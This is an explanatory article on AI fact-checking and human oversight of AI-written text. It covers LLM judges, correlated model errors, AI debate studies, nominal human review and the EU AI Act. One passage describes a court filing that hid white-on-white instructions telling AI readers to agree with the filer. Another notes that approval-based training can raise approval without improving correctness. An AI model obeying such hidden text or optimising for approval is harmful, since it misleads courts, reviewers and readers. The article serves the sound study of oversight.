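The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and took the most common label. They measured confidence as the share of usable runs that produced this label. If 46 of 50 usable runs labelled a sentence about the bus pass accurate, confidence would be 92% and a service might accept the verdict. If only 28 did, confidence would be 56% and a person should look at the sentence.

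Jain and colleagues tested the checker on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Careful human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The checker matched 87.7% of these labels. Paid participants who could search the web matched 75.1% when they worked alone, and 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote on each sentence. The participants were not trained fact-checkers, so the checker may not be better than a professional.

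### When to pass a claim to a person

An AI checker can score each claim by how likely it is to be supported, and a service can have people check every claim that scores below a threshold. Suppose the checker scores 1,000 claims, 100 of which are unsupported. The lowest-scoring 120 claims include 75 of the unsupported ones, the next 180 include 18, and the remaining 700 include 7. Suppose also that people take two minutes to check each claim and catch 80% of the unsupported claims they see.

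| Claims that people check | Human time | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 |
| The lowest 120 | 4 hours | 40 |
| The lowest 300 | 10 hours | 26 |
| All 1,000 | 33 hours | 20 |

Checking stops 60 errors in the first four hours, about 14 in the next six, and fewer than six in the last 23. The service could save even the first four hours by automatically deleting the lowest 120 claims, but this would delete 45 supported claims along with the 75 unsupported ones.

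Jain and colleagues had the best results with a threshold of about 0.62, which left 280 of the 1,918 sentences for people to judge. The checker was right on 60.5% of these, and the participants' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Using the participants' verdicts there raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more sentences judged correctly. This took around 60 hours of the participants' time, since five or six people judged each sentence and they averaged 25 judgments an hour.

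Having people judge more sentences would not have helped, because the combination was more accurate than the AI alone only at thresholds below about 0.74. At 0.75, people would have had to judge 611 sentences, and the checker was at least as reliable as they were on most of the additional ones. The table above doesn't show this problem because its figures are based on the assumption that people never reject a supported claim.

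### Correcting an AI judge's score

Services also use AI checkers to measure how accurate a system is overall. If an AI judge accepts 90% of a chatbot's answers, the chatbot's accuracy is not necessarily 90%, because the judge accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out the relationship:

share accepted = *A* × *r* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *d*)

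- *A* is the true accuracy.
- *r* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts.
- *d* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, which is its catch rate.

Solving for *A* gives

*A* = (share accepted + *d* − 1) / (*r* + *d* − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of all answers and 95% of the correct ones. If it rejects 80% of the wrong ones, the true accuracy is 0.70/0.75, or 93%. If it rejects only 50% of them, the true accuracy is 0.40/0.45, or 89%. The raw score of 90% is therefore too low in the first case and too high in the second. With the public version of Oumi's judge, the raw score is likely too low.

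To estimate *r* and *d*, people label a sample of answers as right or wrong, and the service counts how many of each kind the judge accepts. A small labeled sample makes the corrected result much less precise. Suppose the 90% comes from 1,000 answers. If the judge is perfect, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points. If the service instead estimates *r* at 95% and *d* at 80% from 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the margin around the corrected 93% is about 6 points.

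Most of that uncertainty comes from *r*, since most of the chatbot's answers are right. Labelling 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones would reduce the margin to about 5 points without adding labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot sample to find out which kind of answer needs more labels.

The correction requires *r* + *d* to be greater than 1. A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones does not distinguish between them, so no formula can correct its results. The judge's error rates must also be the same on the new answers as on the labelled sample, which may not be true if a different AI system wrote the new answers.

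### Shared blind spots

An AI checker is least useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system that wrote the text. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong. If the checker misses 20% of these, 1% of all drafts reach the public with an error. If it misses 60% because it resembles the system that wrote them, 3% do. A service that measured the checker's catch rate on another system's drafts would expect an error rate of 1% when the actual rate was 3%.

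Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

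Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the judge's company, because the judge accepted any wrong answer it would also have given.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, which was lower than the best single model's score of 90.5%.

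*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.391, any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The answer key may be wrong on some of the 51, which would make every judge look wrong.

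A checker from a different company can still make many of the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies on one test, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. But the open-weight models were less accurate on that test, and panels of models with more independent errors did not always have the most accurate majority vote.

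People and AI checkers also make partly different errors. In Jain and colleagues' test, people's accuracy fell less than the checker's on sentences where the checker had low confidence. This is why passing those sentences to people improved the result, even though people were less accurate overall.

### Numbers with the wrong source

Some checks don't need a language model, but they can accept unsupported claims. Suppose an AI system answers that a replacement bus pass costs £66, and the cited page contains the number 66 only as the qualifying age. A program that searches the page for "66" will accept the claim.

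*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied this fault in papers by AI research agents, which run experiments and write up the results. Human annotators, who could not see any automatic verdicts, traced 211 reported numbers to the agents' files. They found the right source for 158. Another 47 belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only 6 had no source in the files. A check that only searched for the number accepted roughly nine in ten of those that lacked the right source.

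The researchers' own program first finds every entry in the result files that matches a number in the paper after rounding. It then compares the words around the number with the labels on each entry, and repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly different, false numbers. It certifies the original number only if the words match well enough and none of the false numbers scores as high.

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program certified this number because it found 0.87487 under a label containing "entropy" and "bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the program did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting.

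The program certified 85 numbers, and the annotators had traced 78 of them to the right source, or 92% (range 84% to 97%). In papers that the researchers set aside until they had finalized the program's rules, it was 27 out of 29. These figures may be slightly too high, because when the main annotator relabelled 20 of the earlier claims without seeing the original labels, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards "wrong source".

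Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the evidence to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 95% of the correctly sourced numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The program accepted only 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers. On claims that the researchers had not used to tune any method, 51 of the 52 numbers accepted by both the program and the model were correct. Two checkers that work in different ways can therefore give much stronger evidence together than either gives alone.

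The program certifies only about 23% of all numbers, and most of the uncertified ones are correct. A service that deleted them would lose more correct claims than incorrect ones, so a person needs to check them. The method also requires complete files in which every value is labeled. Official tables of tax rates and benefit thresholds come close to this, but ordinary guidance pages usually don't.

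### What to show the person who takes over

When a checker refers a doubtful claim to a person, the service has to choose how much of the checker's work to show that person. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of showing it, each on a separate group of about 72 people, and compared them with a group that had no help. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, only the version with search results and selected quotations clearly improved accuracy.

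When the checker's verdict was right, people who saw the quotations but not the verdict were accurate 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without the quotations. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Irons and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared retrieved passages with an AI's justification.

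In a further round, people who had the quotations judged 84.5% of these sentences correctly by majority vote. Combining their verdicts with the checker's raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, the best result in the study.

The benefit did not last into a later round with the same pool of participants, who had become more practised. People working without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. An aid that helps new reviewers may therefore hinder them a few months later, and a service would have to repeat the test to find out.

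Summaries of the evidence are quicker to read than the original pages. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) had 200 paid workers in the United States judge 120 statements that PolitiFact had rated on a six-level scale from "Pants on Fire" to "True". Half of the workers could open the original web pages, and the other half could open only summaries by a small language model, Llama 3 8B.

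Workers with and without the summaries chose the same level as PolitiFact about 31% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. The summaries reduced the average time for a judgment from about 2 minutes 22 seconds to 2 minutes 3 seconds, so workers could make about 15% more judgments in the same time. In their conclusion, Roitero and colleagues claim that workers completed nearly twice as many, but their figures do not support this.

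Workers who read summaries agreed with each other more often but were no more accurate. One possible reason is that a summary leaves out the same details for everyone, giving readers a shared blind spot like the ones AI models share. The researchers did not test this explanation or check the summaries for errors. In both groups, about 85% of workers opened only one source per statement, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who compare several.

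### Critiques and debates

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. By 2022, researchers were also training language models to criticise AI-written text. Prover-verifier training, introduced in 2024, rewards a model for writing solutions that a weaker model can check.

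Early results were mixed. According to Jain and colleagues, the 2024 critic model CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Debate helped mostly when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. Any training that rewards a model for winning people's approval can raise approval without making the answers more correct.

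Two newer experiments tested debate on people who often started with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims about the disease before and after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, which cited sources and answered their questions. For comparison, participants judged claims with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

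*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known scientific topics, such as the risks of mirror life. Each of the 507 participants in the full study judged one claim. The researchers made sure that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic, which helps to explain the low starting accuracy.

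| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved people's judgments in both studies, but a single adviser did not. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judges still had the right answer at the end. Like the single adviser, an ordinary AI-generated explanation usually makes only one case, although nobody has instructed it to defend a false one.

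Among Rahman and colleagues' sceptical participants, the advantage of debate over the single adviser could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues' 57.6% means that 53 of 92 people chose correctly between two options, which is a clear improvement on where they started but not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's votes after the debate, and giving more weight to confident people, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

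A weaker AI model can't simply replace the human judge. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. Most of the other models showed no clear change.

Jain and colleagues also tried a form of debate, in which people saw one AI-generated argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This did not improve their accuracy. The lack of rebuttals may be why, but the sentences had also been difficult for the checker.

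Debate is also slow. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study lasted about 11 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking 100 claims would take about 18 hours and yield about seven more correct judgments, or one every two and a half hours. That much time could be worthwhile for a disputed claim on a widely read page.

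## When human review becomes nominal

A debate that takes 11 minutes per claim helps only if reviewers have that much time. Reviewers with too much to read can keep approving text long after they have stopped checking it. Lack of time is the best documented cause of nominal oversight, but reviewers with plenty of time may also approve nearly everything, for instance because errors are rare or because they cannot see the evidence.

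*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) traces the worry about nominal human review to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people with the work they are worst at, which is watching a machine that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way.

### Too little time

Naito's preprint expresses the time problem as an inequality. Review can be thorough only if

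*N* × *L* ≤ *C*.

- *N* is the number of items that need review in a period.
- *L* is the reviewer time that one item takes at the required depth.
- *C* is the review capacity, meaning the reviewer time available in that period.

The argument is theoretical, and Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, because no institution has yet measured where its own limit lies.

Suppose a council's AI system writes 600 summaries a week and a proper review takes 20 minutes, so reviewing them all takes 200 hours. If the reviewers have only 150 hours, they can check 450 summaries, and the other 150 are published unread. If 5% of summaries contain an error, that is 30 a week, of which about 22.5 are among the reviewed summaries. Reviewers who catch 80% of these stop 18. The remaining 12 reach the public, compared with 6 if the reviewers had the full 200 hours.

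The reviewers could instead spend 15 minutes on every summary. In Lijo's search model, a check that catches 80% of errors in 20 minutes catches 70% in 15, so they would miss only 9 errors. But if they spend the first 10 minutes of each check finding and opening the sources, the shorter check catches 55%, and they would miss about 13. In that case, checking fewer summaries for the full 20 minutes is better.

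Overload is hard to notice from inside because the weekly report still shows the same number of corrections. If the system writes 6,000 summaries a week and the reviewers still have 150 hours, they read the same 450 summaries and stop the same 18 errors, but the full output now contains 300 errors. The catch rate for the whole output has dropped to 6%, so the public reads almost what it would have read without a review.

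Hiring helps for a while. If the load grows by 30% a year, it doubles when 1.3^*t* = 2, which gives

*t* = ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 2.6 years.

An organisation whose reviewers can just keep up therefore gains 2.6 years by doubling their hours, if capacity is otherwise flat. Gaining another 2.6 years means doubling the hours again, which adds twice as many hours as the first doubling. The council is already 50 hours short, so going from 150 hours to 300 would cover its load for only a year and a half. Slowing the growth of the load would help more, since at 15% a year an organisation that can just keep up gains five years by doubling its hours.

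The 30% figure is an illustration, but sudden jumps do happen. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

Naito limits the argument to fields that meet four conditions: errors can do severe harm, no mechanical test settles what is correct, a person or organisation answers for the errors, and anyone may submit material. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals meet all four, but few public information services do. Wikipedia comes closest, because anyone can add text that no program can confirm, but errors in most of its articles could not do severe harm. Community Notes is open to many AI writers, but overload there keeps notes hidden. A council decides how many summaries it publishes, so it is responsible for any overload of its reviewers.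 Search engines have no reviewer for each answer, so they have no such review that could become nominal.

The best evidence that time pressure changes reviewers' decisions comes from patents. The US Patent Office gives senior examiners fewer hours per application. An examiner of artificial intelligence applications gets 45.1 hours for each one at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used this rule to study the effect of time, following individual examiners through their promotions with data on 1.4 million applications.

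As a patent examiner's review time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and less often rejected an invention as obvious, which takes especially long to argue. The additional patents seem to have been weaker, since their owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

The Patent Office mostly assigns applications at random within a field, so promoted examiners did not simply receive better ones. The last promotions also free examiners from supervision, but earlier ones only cut the time allowed per application, which helps to separate the effect of less time from that of less supervision. The study measures how many patents examiners grant, not how many they grant in error, so its conclusion that hurried examiners approve invalid patents rests on the assumption that examiners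 with enough time usually decide correctly.

The evidence on AI drafts so far comes mainly from workplace reports. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang write that writers used to do about 80% of the work on a document and reviewers 20%, and that generative AI has reversed the proportions. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". The percentages are impressions from a comment article, not measurements. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes in theory how reviewers then continue to approve work but rely on proxy signals instead of understanding it. For example, a reviewer might approve a summary about bus passes because it has plenty of links.

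### Errors too rare to hold attention

People also find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Naito cites a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues on how often people miss rare items in visual searches. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the same pattern in research on monitoring, where people detect a signal less reliably as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. Comparing a paragraph with its source is a different task, so the size of the effect on editors is uncertain.

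Fewer errors can escape review even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose that a better AI system cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, and that the reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 40% because they so rarely find anything. Out of 1,000 drafts, 6 errors now escape instead of 20. But the review has become close to nominal, because reviewers work the same number of hours to stop 4 errors instead of 80.

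### No access to the evidence

*If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, an opinion article by Hopkins, a British public sector practitioner with a background in investigations, describes court cases in which even careful reviewers could not have found the fault by reading the document alone. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, AI-generated transcripts of a hearing carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not made them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies.

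In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a man hid tiny white text on a white background in his court filings, most of it instructions for any AI system to agree with him. The trick failed because the court did not use AI to decide on the filing. A web page could contain similar hidden text, and an editor who opened the page to check an AI summary of it would see nothing wrong.

Reviewers do better when they have the evidence in front of them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked the paperwork in court cases over debt. With an AI assistant that gave citations, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed, 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and the legal time limit, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They also worked 24% to 34% faster. Like a question about the age limit for a bus pass, these questions are narrow, and their answers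 are in the file.

*For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports an even larger effect. Human review cut clinically significant errors in notes written by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, reviewers removed all such errors from about 88% of the notes that had them. Errors were easier to catch here because they were frequent and a clinician who has seen the patient knows what the note should contain. Even so, the review warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

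### Too little expertise

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes Dratsch and colleagues' experiment on automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
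|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of them could see the image. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group was wrong on more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was bad. The AI was simulated, and the figures may not carry over to hospitals, let alone to editors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify.

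Reviewers also need to know which check would expose a fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested 36 people on programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others had evidence of the defect but misread it. An editor who proofreads a summary for grammar and confirms that one link works is also running a generic check.

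Review teams can also lose expertise over time. Tate and Yang warn that overloaded experts resign and that their junior replacements trust AI text more and approve it faster. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) calls oversight "compliance theatre" once reviewers can no longer overrule a system on good grounds. Neither article measures how quickly this happens.

### No power to refuse

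The default outcome when a reviewer does nothing matters as much as the reviewer's formal authority. US law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner must grant the patent unless they set out reasons against it. Examiners who run short of time therefore end up approving applications. Community Notes has the opposite default and doesn't show a note until enough contributors have rated it helpful. A council could likewise publish no summary until a named person has approved it, though reviewers under pressure could still approve summaries without reading them.

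A reviewer's refusal must also apply to the version that is released. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI draft, removed them and prepared a corrected document. The uncorrected draft was filed anyway. Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version, so that any later change is visible.

### No penalty for passing errors

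Checking takes effort, and a reviewer who skips it will usually get away with it if most drafts are sound. Suppose a check takes five minutes, worth €2 to the reviewer, and catches 80% of errors. If the reviewer cares only about their own costs, checking is worthwhile only when

penalty × *q* × 0.8 > €2.

The penalty for a missed error would have to exceed €25 at an error rate of 10%, €250 at 1%, and €2,500 at 0.1%. If only one missed error in ten is discovered, each figure rises tenfold. Most reviewers care about more than penalties, but the incentive to check clearly weakens as errors become rarer. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* likewise concludes that as AI systems improve, organisations have to pay more for vigilance or they lose it without noticing.

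Heavy penalties for reviewers would be unfair if someone else sets their workload. In a 2019 article, Madeleine Elish calls someone in this situation a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A person placed in an automated process can similarly absorb the blame for its failures without having had real control over it. An editor given 90 seconds per summary is in that position, and a penalty would do more good if it fell on whoever set that limit.

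### Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Of the 41 laws and guidance documents Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

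Green begins with evidence that people are poor at judging algorithms. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in the United States often override risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green reasons that if human review doesn't remove the errors, requiring it mainly makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt.

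Such a rule also shifts blame to the people using the system. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that if officials trust a system so little that people must keep overriding it, they should improve it or stop using it.

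Public information carries a similar risk, since people may relax once they know of a check, as one of Dang and Nguyen's students did. If the check is nominal, a label announcing it makes readers less cautious without protecting them from errors.

Green's evidence, however, comes largely from predictions and identifications, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where a judge cannot look up the answer. An editor can look up the age limit for a bus pass. In the studies of debt cases and medical notes, people corrected many errors when they had the evidence at hand. This weakens the claim that people can't oversee AI systems, at least for facts with a clear source. It weakens the claim less for questions such as whether a summary has left out a condition.

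Another reply is that organisations can design effective oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a framework for doing so and counts oversight as effective only if it reduces the occurrence and severity of harm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Organisations can use such lists to plan oversight, but the lists are not evidence that organisations meet the requirements.

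Green accepts part of this. He leaves open how much design improvements can help, and mentions promising methods such as having people form their own judgment before they see the algorithm's. He also does not want algorithms to run without people. Under his proposal, an agency must first show by experiment that people can oversee the system, and the public or an elected body must then approve its use. The dispute is therefore about the burden of proof. Current rules mostly presume that a reviewer makes a system safer, while Green would require the agency to prove it.

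### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), this means that the people overseeing a system know what it can and can't do, guard against automation bias, read its results correctly, and can reject a result or shut the system down. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority to do it.

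This is a stronger standard than Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation might try to satisfy that wording by putting any person into the process, although regulators say rubber-stamping doesn't count. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who monitors a system and can really intervene may protect people better than someone who approves every decision with little scrutiny. Similarly, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in practice overturn its output.

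Most public information services fall outside Article 14 because the Act does not class them as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, policing, migration and access to essential public benefits. The list includes systems that assess whether someone qualifies for such a benefit, but generally not those that explain the rules to anyone who asks. Article 50(4), a separate rule on labelling AI text, matters more for publishers.

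An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed even the duties for high-risk services, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 addresses several factors that determine whether review is nominal, including reviewers' expertise, automation bias and the power to refuse. But Naito points out that such mandates specify what reviewers must do without specifying how they can keep up with the volume.

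### How to detect nominal review

The most direct test is to plant errors. A manager inserts known mistakes into drafts, counts how many the reviewers find, and removes the rest before publication. If reviewers find 40 of 50, the catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reviewers also see more errors this way, which may help them stay attentive.

When a manager plants errors to test reviewers, the result depends on which errors are planted. Crude ones would make almost any reviewer look good. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had falsified. The experts caught 55% of the falsified ratings that were four points off, but only 29% of those two points off.

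Reviewers may also miss the AI system's own errors more often than planted ones, because the system's mistakes tend to look plausible. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on software security, suggests a measure that would suit editors as well:

*ρ* = (share of the AI's own errors missed) / (share of planted errors missed).

If a thorough recheck shows that reviewers missed half of the AI's own errors but only 20% of the planted ones, *ρ* is 2.5 and the planted errors were too easy to spot. Ghanem adds that when people read a machine's verdict before forming a view, their judgments are no longer independent of its mistakes.

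An easier test is to compare the number of refusals with the known error rate. If 30 of 600 drafts contain an error and the reviewers correct or send back only six drafts, they cannot have caught more than 20% of the errors. A high number of refusals is much weaker evidence of how well reviewers catch errors. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors overall and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. With 1,000 items and an error rate of 5%, reviewers with the same rates would object to 117 items but miss 28 of the 50 errors.

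Edits can also be a misleading sign of careful review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians edited nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them, so they were clearly not approving everything unread. But the drafts tended to be longer than the clinicians' own replies, and some of the edits may only have shortened them.

Review times can show that a reviewer didn't read the material. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word summary takes two and a half minutes to read, and two cited pages of 1,200 words each take another ten. If a log shows approvals after one minute, the reviewer hasn't read the whole summary, let alone the sources. The council that tried to spread 150 hours over 6,000 summaries would have allowed 90 seconds for each. Long review times are weaker evidence, because a page can stay open while the reviewer does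 something else.

### If the AI makes fewer mistakes than people

Even when review is nominal, readers may be better off if the AI system is more accurate than the staff it replaces. Suppose 4% of staff-written pages contain an error and 1% of AI-written pages do. Out of 600 pages, 6 would contain an error instead of 24, even if nobody checked them. That is an improvement if the errors are equally serious.

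However, that argument supports dropping the review rather than keeping it in name. The council could save the reviewers' hours and tell readers that no person checks the text. It would also need to know that the 1% figure is right, which it can't learn from reviewers who approve everything.

Nominal reviewers would also miss a rise in the error rate, because they stop no errors before or after it. If an update raises the rate from 1% to 8%, reviewers who catch 80% of errors will go from stopping about 5 in a week of 600 drafts to stopping about 38, an increase that should alarm someone.

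Naito replies to the objection by counting total harm. If AI tools triple the number of applications companies send to a review agency, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency will still approve 50% more harmful products than before. This argument is convincing for drugs, where each bad approval can hurt people, but less so for information, because three times as many pages may also help more readers. The chance that a given reader encounters an error is then the fairer measure, unless nobody needed the additional pages.

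### Fewer items, better targeting, more reviewers or no AI text

The council with 600 summaries a week and 150 hours could respond in several ways. As before, the table assumes that 5% of summaries contain an error and that reviewers catch 80% of errors. For review by risk, it assumes that the council can identify the safest summaries, of which only 1% contain an error, and leave those unread. For summaries written by staff, it assumes that each takes 40 minutes, 3% contain an error and nobody checks them. The last column shows the results if demand grows by 30% with no further change in staff.

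| Response | Summaries a week | Staff hours | Escaped errors now | Escaped errors a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 600 | 150 | 12 | 21 |
| Publish only what reviewers can check | 450 | 150 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Review the riskiest first | 600 | 150 | 7 | 10 or more |
| Hire more reviewers | 600 | 200 | 6 | 15 |
| Refuse AI text | 225 | 150 | 7 | 7 |

Publishing less gives the best result, and the result lasts because the number of summaries can't exceed what the reviewers can check. However, it leaves 150 summaries missing, rising to 330 after a year. People who wanted them may turn to a search overview that nobody has reviewed, and the table doesn't count the errors they read there.

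Services that accept text from outsiders can limit how much each person submits. Frakes and Wasserman (Hamilton Project, 2023) proposed limiting repeat patent applications and giving examiners more time. Naito simulated a limit on submissions combined with a waiting time for unusually long or complex ones. In the median run, this postponed overload by three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. The gain depends on assumed growth rates and disappears in most runs if submitters learn to evade the rules within about six years. Even with both measures, half of the demand exceeded capacity by the tenth year.

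Reviewing by risk takes no additional hours, but its effectiveness depends on how well cases are sorted by risk. A service can't infer how much review it needs from an AI system's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases with one system and 29.6% with the other.

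Reading only what an AI checker flags would also be risky. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that to 25. When it flagged all of them, the figures were 21 and 27. A gap remained because the AI could not detect some kinds of error. The council should therefore keep some of its 150 hours for reading summaries chosen at random.

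Adding reviewers is the obvious solution when the workload is stable. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every patent examiner had as many hours as those at grade GS-7, the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points. The benefit wears off if the workload keeps growing, as the table's last column shows.

Refusing AI text suits services that receive text from others, such as Wikipedia, because it removes much of the checking, provided that editors can recognise AI text. *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), an earlier preprint by Naito, argues for using less AI in high-loss fields for similar reasons. The case is weaker for a council that writes its own pages. Under the table's assumptions, its staff would write half as many summaries as they could check, and 3% of the summaries they wrote would contain an error, compared with 1% of the AI summaries that a reviewer had properly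 read. The comparison would reverse if staff wrote more accurately, or if reviewers caught much less than 80% of the AI's errors, so the council would have to measure both before choosing.
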